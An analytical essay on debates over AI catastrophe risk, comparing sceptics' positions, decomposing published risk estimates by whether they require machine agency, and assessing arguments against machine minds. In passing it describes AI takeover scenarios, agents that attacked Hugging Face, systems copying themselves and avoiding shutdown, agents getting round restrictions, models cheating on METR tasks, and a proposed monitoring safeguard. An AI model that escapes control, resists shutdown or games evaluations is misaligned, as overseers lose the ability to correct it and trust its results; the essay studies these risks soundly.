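Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are often grouped with deflationists, make a case that doesn't depend on AI systems lacking minds, goals or agency. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that viewing AI as a humanlike intelligence is currently neither accurate nor useful, but they write much more about how long organisations take to adopt a technology and how people can keep control of it. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they reject the label "AI skeptics" and point out that they compare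 AI to electricity.

The sceptics argue that a new capability has no effect on the world until someone builds a product around it, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to step in. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A program that could rewrite itself overnight would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. The sceptics expect slow change even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, and they warn readers who were disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025 that a weak model is no evidence for their view.

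The sceptics accept the dangers of misuse, accidents and harm to society, but call catastrophic misalignment (disaster from a system that acts against its makers' or users' intentions) "speculative". They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might find out. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The example also shows that a speculative risk can deserve a good deal of attention until someone has settled it.

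They have become less confident that AI can be controlled. The 2025 guide said that controlling AI without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. In September 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that control is "not a solved problem". They still think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they remain cautiously optimistic. But they now say that controlling more capable agents will require enough investment in research, usable tools and changes to how AI companies are run, and nobody has yet guaranteed that investment. They also want the companies to be liable for what their agents do.

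One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions also looks less safe, though it hasn't been refuted. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people gave more of a small bonus to charity when AI tried to persuade them than when professional fundraisers did. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that giving away such small sums is hardly against anyone's interests.

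Other sceptics haven't changed their minds. In October 2026, Lehmann interviewed the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan about the same incidents for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Kaplan still thought the doomers were wrong and that the real risks lay elsewhere.

### The positions compared

In the table, "not ruled out" means that the writers' main argument would leave the danger in place even if it succeeded.

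| Sceptics | Misuse | Accidents and faulty measures | Harm by companies, employers or states | Treating programs as people | Machine takeover | Worst outcome, and why no worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it worsens the others | No | Extinction, though people can still choose otherwise |
| Bender and Hanna | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main danger | Yes | No | Severe harm to many people; the machines aren't capable of more |
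| Landgrebe and Smith | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | No | No machine rule; general intelligence is impossible |
| Heylighen | Yes | Yes | Not ruled out | Yes | Only from agents that copy themselves and evolve | An adaptive parasite; present models have no drive to compete |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main danger | Yes | Speculative | Extremely serious harm to society; adoption is slow and people can keep control |

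Other deflationists have narrower concerns. Anil Seth and Shannon Vallor write mostly about people who misjudge what machines are, and Eryk Salvaggio about unreliable agents acting in large numbers.

### What predicts concern

Beliefs about machine minds do not determine how much people worry about AI. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* calls for fear and aggressive regulation, though it states that AI agents aren't alive and can't feel excitement. Gary Marcus, who doubts AI's abilities, signed the pause letter. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has dismissed the idea that AI will take over the world, yet in 2022 he proposed a design for machines that he expected to have the equivalent of emotions.

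Views on how capable AI is and how far institutions can be trusted explain these positions better. Bender and Hanna have little trust in companies but think the machines are too weak to end the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much more capable machines but trust organisations to introduce them gradually. People who fear a catastrophe usually expect powerful machines and doubt that companies or governments will control them in time. Lanier is an exception, since he thinks even "dumb" algorithms might cause a catastrophe if people behave foolishly.

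A 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute gives this explanation some support. In the study, 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the danger spent weeks discussing it. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. The groups differed far less about the next thousand years, giving 40% and 30% as the chance of severe harm from AI, including extinction or a collapse in population or well-being. One of the most informative questions they found was whether testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Testers could check for all three abilities without deciding whether the system has a mind. However, the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the groups' estimates for 2100.

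Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of opinion, which see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. These views differ on whether people can stay in control as well as on whether AI is an agent, so the dispute may not be only about minds. The survey also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. Familiarity with these ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them.

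Neither study settles the question, because the first was small and its participants were selected because they disagreed, and the second can't separate causes. Nobody seems to have asked the same experts about machine minds, capability and institutions and then compared how well each set of answers predicts concern. The answers would be hard to separate anyway. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, base their low view of AI's capability on a theory of the mind.

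Narayanan and Kapoor think the two camps have different worldviews and that evidence is unlikely to reconcile them. But they changed their own minds about control after a summer of incidents, without having to change their view of what the agents were. This suggests that evidence can at least narrow the gap.

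## Dividing estimates of catastrophe by whether they need machine agency

People who worry about AI often give a single figure for the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists several, including 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in the field. To discount such a figure, a deflationist has to know how much of it depends on goal-like behaviour by machines. Nearly all of Yudkowsky's figure depends on such behaviour, because it is about losing control of a superintelligent system. Amodei's combines the risk of a model going wrong with the risk of people, organisations and states doing so, and he doesn't say how much each contributes.

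Few people have published a breakdown. The two most useful date from 2020 and 2023, so they record what some researchers thought before today's AI agents existed.

### The 2020 survey

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios had occurred. Their answers therefore show which scenarios they considered most likely if a catastrophe happened, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

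| Scenario | What happens | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world. | Agency-dependent |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and people lose control for good. | Agency-dependent |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AI pursues what is easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. | Unclear |
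| War | People fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI. | Agency-independent |
| Misuse | People intentionally use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war. | Agency-independent |
| Other | Anything else | Unclear |

The sorting in the last column is not part of the survey. Part 1 of *What failure looks like* is the hardest scenario to place. Market and career incentives could produce it without any goal-like behaviour, and the survey told respondents to exclude cases where either of the first two scenarios also occurred. But the scenario counts only if the loss is permanent, and some respondents may have assumed it would be permanent because the systems would resist correction.

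The median answer was between 10 and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The averages were higher, at 15 to 18% and 25%. The figures needn't add up to 100%, because respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Going by the averages, the two agency-dependent scenarios together had roughly three tenths of the total probability, as did the two agency-independent ones, and the two unclear rows had the other four tenths. The survey is decent evidence that these researchers didn't think only about takeover, but it doesn't show whether most of the risk they saw needed machine agency.

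Respondents disagreed a great deal, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6. Most (69%) said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggest that these respondents may have come to think other disasters would happen first, not necessarily that superintelligence had become less plausible.

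The survey's designers also warned readers to treat the results cautiously, partly because the scenarios might not be mutually exclusive. They defined an existential catastrophe due to AI very broadly, as any that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented, had anyone built it. The designers had meant to include such cases but agreed that respondents might not have realised this.

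### Christiano's figures

Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, published estimates in 2023. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

That total includes a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 9% chance that most people die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The remaining 15% is the chance that humanity ruins its future in some other way during a period of very fast change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Only the takeover clearly requires goal-like behaviour from machines. The other two outcomes account for 24 of the 46 points, or just over half.

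This division is rough. A dystopia might be permanent only if machines kept enforcing it after its founders died, which would require goal-like behaviour. Christiano defines a takeover as a world governed by AI systems that don't share our values or care much about helping us, and that could happen without any system seizing power if people gradually handed over decisions.

Christiano also said he would not describe some of the deaths outside a takeover as "from AI", because AI would only have sped up the changes that led to them. A deflationist can agree and still have reason to worry about the 24 points.

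He asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and wrote that he might say 50% one day and 66% or 33% the next. Swings of that size are larger than the difference between 22% and 24%, so his figures can't establish which kind of risk is greater. They do show that he thought the other routes were about as dangerous as takeover, which he took very seriously. Only one of his guesses, the 15% chance that systems built directly by humans would take over, had much to do with his job. The remaining 7 points of the 22% takeover figure are for systems that AI builds later.

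Others who have given similar breakdowns disagree with him. A reader who replied to his post put takeover at 24% and all forms of doom at 31%, which leaves 7 percentage points for everything else. This reader thought the world was robust enough that derailing it would take active effort. Another writer has since put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that people use AI to cause such an outcome at about 8%.

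### Newer breakdowns

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare types of AI risk. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The 272 experts, consulted between September and November 2025, estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no extra precautions.

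| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Unclear |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Agency-independent |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | Agency-independent |
| Misalignment | about 17% | Mostly agency-dependent |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | Unclear |
| False information | 12.8% | Agency-independent |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. A race between developers ("competitive dynamics") could lead to almost any of the other risks. Even "misalignment" includes specification gaming, which doesn't require goal-like behaviour. The intervals around the estimates are wide and overlap, so the order of the rows means little. With what the study called pragmatic mitigations, the estimates fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for power centralisation and 9% for misalignment.

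These experts counted a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far short of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. The ranking could easily change at that threshold, because a cyberattack can cost $100 billion without threatening anyone's survival, whereas a takeover, if it happened at all, would be more likely to be permanent.

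LLMs gave contrasting answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 LLMs for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI, and for its most likely cause. The median probability was 10%. Loss of control over AI was named as the most likely cause in 88% of the answers, a race to deploy AI in 10%, and malicious use in 0%.

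Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes polls of experts, so they add little to what people have already written. The 88% is the share of answers that named loss of control, not its share of the risk. Each answer could name only one cause, so if every model had given loss of control a 51% share of the risk and misuse 49%, the figure would have been 100%. The prompt's definition of loss of control also included systems that optimise a flawed objective to an extreme degree.

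*We made a map of the doom debate* notes that people in AI disagree about which threat is the worst as well as about how large the total risk is. Its tool lets people divide their own estimate by type of threat and see how it changes with their assumptions. Tools like this may provide better data.

### A formula for discounting

Suppose someone has divided an estimate into I, the agency-independent risk, and D, the agency-dependent risk. A deflationist can then recalculate the total:

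risk = I + D × [(1 − d) + d × r]

Here d is the deflationist's credence in the deflationary view. If that view is false, which has probability 1 − d, all of D remains. If it is true, which has probability d, only a share r of D remains. Agency-independent risk stays in the total regardless of what anyone believes about machine minds.

It may seem that r should be zero, since D is the risk that needs machine agency. But D needs only goal-like behaviour, and a system with no mind may behave in exactly the same way. With Christiano's figures and a credence of 0.9 in the deflationary view, the total is

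24 + 22 × (0.1 + 0.9 × r)

which comes to 26% if r is 0, 36% if r is 0.5 and 46% if r is 1. At r = 1, being almost certain that machines have no minds makes no difference to the risk. At r = 0 it removes 20 points, and more than half of the original total is left.

The result depends heavily on whose estimate we start from. In the table, we set d to 0.9 throughout and treat Yudkowsky's figure as 95%, all of it from takeover.

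| Starting estimate | I | D | Total if r = 0 | Total if r = 0.5 | Total if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 24% | 22% | 26% | 36% | 46% |
| The reader who replied to him | 7% | 24% | 9% | 20% | 31% |
| The writer who fears misuse more | 8% | 2.6% | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| Yudkowsky | 0% | 95% | 10% | 52% | 95% |

The argument about machine minds hardly affects the estimate in the third row. It could greatly change Yudkowsky's, but only if deflation also changes what we expect machines to do. Carlsmith's original estimate is similar in structure to Yudkowsky's but far smaller. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070, and later at more than 10%. With the first figure, the formula gives 0.5% if r is 0 and 5% if r is 1. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought the original estimate was too low. Carlsmith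 wasn't estimating other routes to catastrophe, so his figure doesn't include I.

Using a single value of r is a simplification because deflationary views differ in what they predict. Suppose a critic assigns a 60% probability to the view that AI systems lack only consciousness, which leaves all of D, and 30% to the view that LLMs merely recombine memorised text, which might leave a fifth of it. The remaining 10% goes to the inflationary view. On Christiano's figures, D then falls to 22 × (0.6 + 0.06 + 0.1), or about 17 points. The total falls by only 5 points, to 41%, even though the critic assigns 90% to deflationary views.

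The formula also assumes that D is the risk given that the inflationary view is true. Christiano's 22% isn't quite that, because it reflects all his doubts, possibly including doubts about whether AI systems will behave as if they had goals. If it reflects those doubts too, multiplying by the bracket discounts for them twice, and the totals for low values of r are too low.

### Why the shares mislead

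The categories in a breakdown of catastrophe estimates can overlap. Suppose a terrorist releases an AI agent with instructions to copy itself and resist removal, and the agent succeeds. The catastrophe is misuse because a person intended it, but it also depends on machine agency because it required goal-like behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that loss of control could come about because people deliberately release highly agentic systems, or because AI slowly gains economic, cultural and governmental influence.

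The risk estimates in the Delphi study overlap heavily. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which adds up to at least 180%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures because they didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and because the risks are probably correlated. The 2020 survey avoided some double counting by giving certain scenarios priority. For example, it counted a case that fitted both part 1 and part 2 of *What failure looks like* as part 2, which made the agency-dependent share larger than the opposite rule would have.

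We can avoid the overlap by dividing outcomes instead of causes. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total into existential outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that happen without one, such as gradual disempowerment. No outcome can belong to both groups, though their causes may interact. This division doesn't answer the deflationist's question, because either group could include outcomes that need machine agency. It does show that a survey about sudden disasters will miss part of I.

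One catastrophe can also pre-empt another. If a takeover happens in 2035, a nuclear war that would have happened in 2040 is not counted. Ruling out takeover would therefore reduce the total risk by less than takeover's share of it. Suppose two independent disasters each have a 50% chance of happening on their own and are equally likely to come first. The chance of at least one is 75%, and each accounts for 37.5 percentage points of that. If one of them turns out to be impossible, the total falls to 50%, a drop of 25 points.

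The effect is smaller with Christiano's figures. If takeover and the other disasters each have a steady rate over the same ten years, and whichever happens first prevents the other, removing takeover leaves a risk of about 27%, compared with 24% by simple subtraction. The formula leaves out this effect, so it slightly overstates how much reassurance a deflationary view can provide.

The people who answer such surveys are also an unusual group, so any breakdown will partly reflect who answered. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Attendees of a summit on existential security in February 2026 gave a median of 25% by 2100. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)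 attributes the gap between this audience and the AI researchers partly to who chose to come, and partly to differences in wording and timing. Respondents' specialties probably matter too, since specialists in AI takeover or in autocracy have probably thought of more ways the outcome they study could happen.

Survey respondents may not always report what they think. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about answering a survey, apparently the 2020 one, because they were giving 65% to outcomes that they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their real figures anyway, but others may have adjusted theirs to sound more normal.

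The method behind an estimate can matter more than any of this. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a blogger explains why their estimate rose from 2.76% in 2025 to 17.42% a year later. Most of the increase came from a change in how heavily the blogger discounted their own arguments, and a modest part came from new evidence.

### Risks that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, like a car insurer's, or a precise model, like a poker player's. AI catastrophe has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. Their criticism is fair, and it applies to every percentage in the table above. Readers can still use the calculation to see what their own estimates imply, but it can't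 make those estimates reliable.

They also argue that such probabilities can reflect either limited knowledge or the unpredictability of events. Astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth because their measurements were limited, since it was already either on course or not. When an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the figure mostly reflects unpredictability, and further study is unlikely to settle it. They call a risk speculative only if research might show it to be zero, which excludes nuclear war. Catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss.

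Christiano's comments on his own estimate partly support them. He told a reader that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and that someone confident that it was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his figures. His 22% could therefore reflect roughly even chances that the risk is 44% or close to zero. In that case, good research should eventually move his total from 46% to about 68% or about 24%.

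A deflationist's credence works the same way. Whether AI systems have minds is an unknown fact rather than a chance event, and so is whether systems without minds would behave as if they had goals. The second question is easier to study and matters more in the formula. If r is 1, the risk can be estimated without settling d.

The risks that don't depend on machine agency are speculative too. Nobody knows whether any engineered pathogen could prevent humanity from recovering, or whether a worldwide tyranny could last forever. If neither is possible, some of Christiano's 24 points would have to be subtracted too. Nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as a comparison, certainly could happen, but whether it would be an existential catastrophe is disputed.

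Astronomers could settle the question of YR4 because the asteroid already existed and they could measure it. Much more capable AI systems don't exist yet, so researchers who want to know whether such systems would seek power can only test current ones.

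## Whether a verdict on current models holds for later ones

The view that AI systems have no minds, goals or agency could be right about this year's models but wrong about those of 2030. How long it holds depends on the reasons for it. Some critics base it on the nature of computers in general, some on how developers build today's models, and others on the mistakes those models make.

### Arguments from principle

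John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is the best-known argument that running a program can never produce understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. The rules are so good that people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. Searle still understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer following the same rules would not understand it either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

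The usual reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole room understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and would still understand nothing. Barandiaran and Almendros doubt the argument for a different reason, its scale. Summarising a short essay takes GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, roughly 350 trillion arithmetic operations. A person who did one every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need about 500 million years. Our intuitions about a man with a rulebook may be a poor guide to a process that large.

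In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, Searle's term, which Seth uses for the claim that only living things can be conscious, though some living things may not be. He argues against the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Software can run on any suitable hardware, but Seth thinks the brain's activity can't be separated so cleanly from its material. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by spreading freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons may also fire partly to protect themselves from damaging chemicals, so a program that copied only the pattern of firing might leave out something that matters. A more detailed simulation wouldn't necessarily produce consciousness, just as simulating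 a rainstorm doesn't produce rain.

Seth argues that brains evolved to predict and regulate the state of a body that has to keep itself alive. He thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, and he traces this self-maintenance down to single cells. He accepts that his objections to the computational view don't disprove it, and that scientists still dispute the theory he uses to link metabolism with perception.

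Even if Seth is right, his argument doesn't cover every machine. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Engineers already make "neuromorphic" chips, which work more like neurons and can use less energy, and some researchers connect living neurons to computers. Seth also describes circuits that Adrian Thompson produced by a kind of artificial evolution, some of which depended on the temperature of the room. His argument could stop applying to AI systems if their hardware changed, perhaps just to save electricity.

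### Arguments from architecture

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, base their argument on how developers train language models. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it finds patterns so well that it learns to predict each person's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for comments, it can offer only vague praise. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything.

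Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. A defender of the argument can fairly point out that chatbots have learned from thousands of pages about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. But that means enough text can make up for a lack of experience, at least in practice. Chatbots may still not grasp what "bear" means, but that doesn't matter to an islander facing a bear if the advice works.

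The argument also covers only systems trained on form alone. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training connected words with something outside language. Developers now also train many models on images and on code that the models can run to see what happens. Barandiaran and Almendros think images merely turn a talking library into a talking media library, because the model doesn't explore the world in search of anything it needs. They may be right, but that is a new argument about needs, which the octopus story doesn't establish.

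A bacterium swimming towards sugar illustrates Barandiaran and Almendros's own conditions for autonomous agency. It keeps itself distinct from its surroundings by constantly rebuilding its body (individuality). Because it can die, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it without anybody deciding so (normativity). It also steers its own movement rather than drifting to the sugar on a current (interactional asymmetry).

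Their paper, revised in 2025, considers five additions that engineers use to turn a language model into an agent: memory, planning, checking its own work, tools and cooperation with other agents. The last column of the table applies their conditions to the agents of 2026, but the judgements in that column are not theirs.

| Condition | Chatbot answering one prompt | Agent with memory, tools and a task lasting days |
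|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Not met. People build and maintain everything it runs on. | Not met. Its notes persist, but people still maintain the model and the computers. |
| Normativity | Not met. Its goals come from training and from the user. | Mostly not met. It sets subgoals and checks results, but for a task that somebody gave it. |
| Interactional asymmetry | Barely met. It replies and stops. | Largely met. One instruction can start thousands of actions that nobody specified. |

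Barandiaran and Almendros concede some of this. They compare a bare model to something rolling downhill, and say an agent can partly reshape the hill as it rolls. Of their conditions for agency, interactional asymmetry matters most for risk, because a system that directs its own actions for days can do a lot before anyone checks on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face directed their own actions in this way, though they failed the individuality condition as completely as any chatbot does.

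Heylighen also relies on features that developers can change. He points out that a language model's internal settings stay fixed after training, that it is active only while it processes an input, and that deleting a conversation removes every trace of it. This is a fair description of a basic chatbot, but an agent can keep notes from one task to the next, and a timer can send it a new input every minute. Researchers are also working on models that continue to learn after release.

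His main reason, that language models don't have to keep rebuilding themselves, would still hold after all those changes. He thinks it would hold even for a model with a robot body, because robots are made of inert parts that need only electricity. He thinks researchers may be able to simulate the evolution of self-producing networks, which could help explain how systems acquire drives of their own, but he considers such simulation a fundamentally different kind of computing from today's language models.

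### Arguments from poor performance

Some earlier critics thought machines without bodies would remain incapable of open-ended conversation and humour. Test designers also looked for questions that required common sense. In one test, a program reads that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and has to say what "it" refers to. Barandiaran and Almendros note that researchers have declared this test obsolete, and that models have since passed two successors, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which were meant to be especially hard for them.

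The same paper reports that LLMs still scored far behind people on tests of agents. One reason is that errors build up when nobody is there to correct them. A cook who gets 98% of a recipe right can still end up with eggshells in the mixture and the cake in the fridge. If every step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, then

chance of completing n steps without an error = pⁿ

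If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of finishing a task without a mistake falls to a half after 34 steps. At 99.8%, it falls to a half after 346 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long, so a small improvement at each step can overturn a verdict about long tasks. This calculation is crude, since agents can also notice and repair their mistakes.

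Barandiaran and Almendros mention ARC-AGI-3 as a test on which people still did much better than models. The system being tested plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by acting. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the full version came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Someone who concluded from the March result that language models can't cope with new situations would have had to reconsider within six months.

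The foundation also tested Astra with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, and the score rose to 99.9%. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and it says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has risen over a longer period. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are mostly software work, and a model that fails half the time is far from dependable. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also varied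 greatly with how it counted cheating. The figures are good evidence of rapid growth, but they are a poor guide to exactly what an agent could do in a hospital or a ministry.

High scores can hide what Barandiaran and Almendros, quoting other researchers, call "pockets of unpredictable failure". Critics are right to report these failures for as long as they last. But Salvaggio points out that critics who depend on them undercut their own warnings, since a system that doesn't work doesn't threaten anyone's job. He thinks depending on them also makes critics passive, because if the industry is failing, they need only wait for it to collapse.

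### Reach and reassurance

Searle's Chinese room argument covers every digital computer and assumes that the room's replies are perfect, so it is compatible with any level of capability. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books, Searle concluded from it that computers will not set out on their own to destroy humanity, because they have no beliefs, desires or motives. But he also wrote that it was easy to imagine people programming robots to kill everyone in sight. If he is right, no computer will ever kill out of real malice, but that is no reason to expect a computer trained for a harmless task to behave harmlessly.

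Seth treats intelligence as something a system does, so on his view a good enough simulation of intelligence can count as real intelligence, even if a simulation of consciousness doesn't count as real consciousness.

| Argument | Systems it covers | What it implies about behaviour | What should change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Anything that only runs a program | Nothing | A flaw in the reasoning |
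| Biological naturalism | Conventional digital computers | Very little | Evidence that the brain's biological details don't matter for consciousness, or machines that are in some sense alive |
| The octopus | Systems trained only on text | Failure in situations that the text doesn't prepare them for | Training that connects words with the world, or success in such situations |
| Autonomy conditions | Systems that other people maintain and direct | No self-protection for its own sake | A system that sustains itself and sets its own goals |
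| Poor performance | The models tested | Particular failures | New test results |

Some of this evidence is obtainable. Seth describes statistical measures of whether a system's large-scale activity can be predicted without knowing its finer details. If brains turned out to be predictable in this way, it would be easier to believe that a computer could reproduce everything that matters. ARC-AGI-3 scores have no bearing on that question.

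Test results are the most informative kind of evidence for someone deciding what an agent will be allowed to do next year, but the tests must be repeated for every new model. The Chinese room argument doesn't help with this decision, even though it never needs to be updated for new models.

An argument could in theory apply to later models and still reassure us about their behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible would do this if correct. Seth also raises the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend so closely on living material that no computer could imitate them. That would be very reassuring if someone identified such an ability and showed that a takeover required it, but nobody has. Salvaggio says that it is mathematically impossible to eliminate false statements by language models. But this doesn't limit how rare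 such errors can become, and people can be dangerous even if they make many mistakes.

### Capability and consciousness

Later AI systems are not bound to have minds just because earlier ones passed one supposed limit after another. Seth thinks it is a mistake to assume that consciousness will emerge automatically as AI gets smarter, perhaps when it reaches human level. He attributes the assumption to a mixture of biases. People think that they are special and that language is part of the reason, so when a machine acquires language they tend to assume it is conscious too. Saying that chatbots "hallucinate" also implies that they have experiences, so Seth prefers "confabulate", which means making things up without realising it.

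Capability is somewhat relevant to consciousness. Seth suggests that a creature can feel regret, as opposed to disappointment, only if it can reason about the consequences of different actions. Some experiences may therefore require particular abilities, though having those abilities doesn't guarantee the experience.

Capability matters more when the question is about belief. On the lean view that Grzankowski and colleagues defend, more consistent behaviour would be some evidence of belief. Early or smaller models often missed the wrong name in the question about Moses and the Ark, as people do. When a later model points it out, there is one less reason to doubt that it understands the question. Verdicts that models have mental states can also go out of date. Grzankowski and colleagues limit their claims to chatbots based on language models and set aside brain-like and partly biological machines.

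An agent could start getting round its restrictions years before machines "wake up", or even if they never do, so anyone who expects the danger to begin then is watching for the wrong sign.

### Systems designed to have no goals

Developers could also try to make sure that later systems have no goals. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. The system would be trained to explain the world, with no reward for acting in it or for pleasing people. It could be used as a safeguard on other systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high.

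Bengio and his colleagues are worried about goal-directed behaviour, which requires much less than autonomy in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense. All language models already lack agency by the stricter standard, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so calling a system "non-agentic" doesn't show that it is safe. Anyone who uses the term to claim safety has to explain which behaviour the design prevents.

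A practical weakness of the proposal is that a user could easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent. The user could ask it which action would be most likely to achieve their aim, have ordinary software carry out that action, tell the AI the result and ask again. The combined system would show goal-like behaviour even if the Scientist AI alone showed none. Programmers have already done much the same with language models. A bare model does nothing until someone prompts it, but in spring 2023 programmers began releasing software, such as AutoGPT, that lets a model break a goal into steps and prompt itself.

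Companies have strong reasons to build agents, because customers often want a finished job and not just advice about it. Barandiaran and Almendros cite reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were counting on agents to make generative AI profitable. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would also do the work better, since they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. But cost is a reason not to build them. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, agents make up for their lack of real purpose by repeatedly producing plans, checking them and reasoning at length, which uses a great deal of computing. A plain question-answering system may remain better value for simple jobs.

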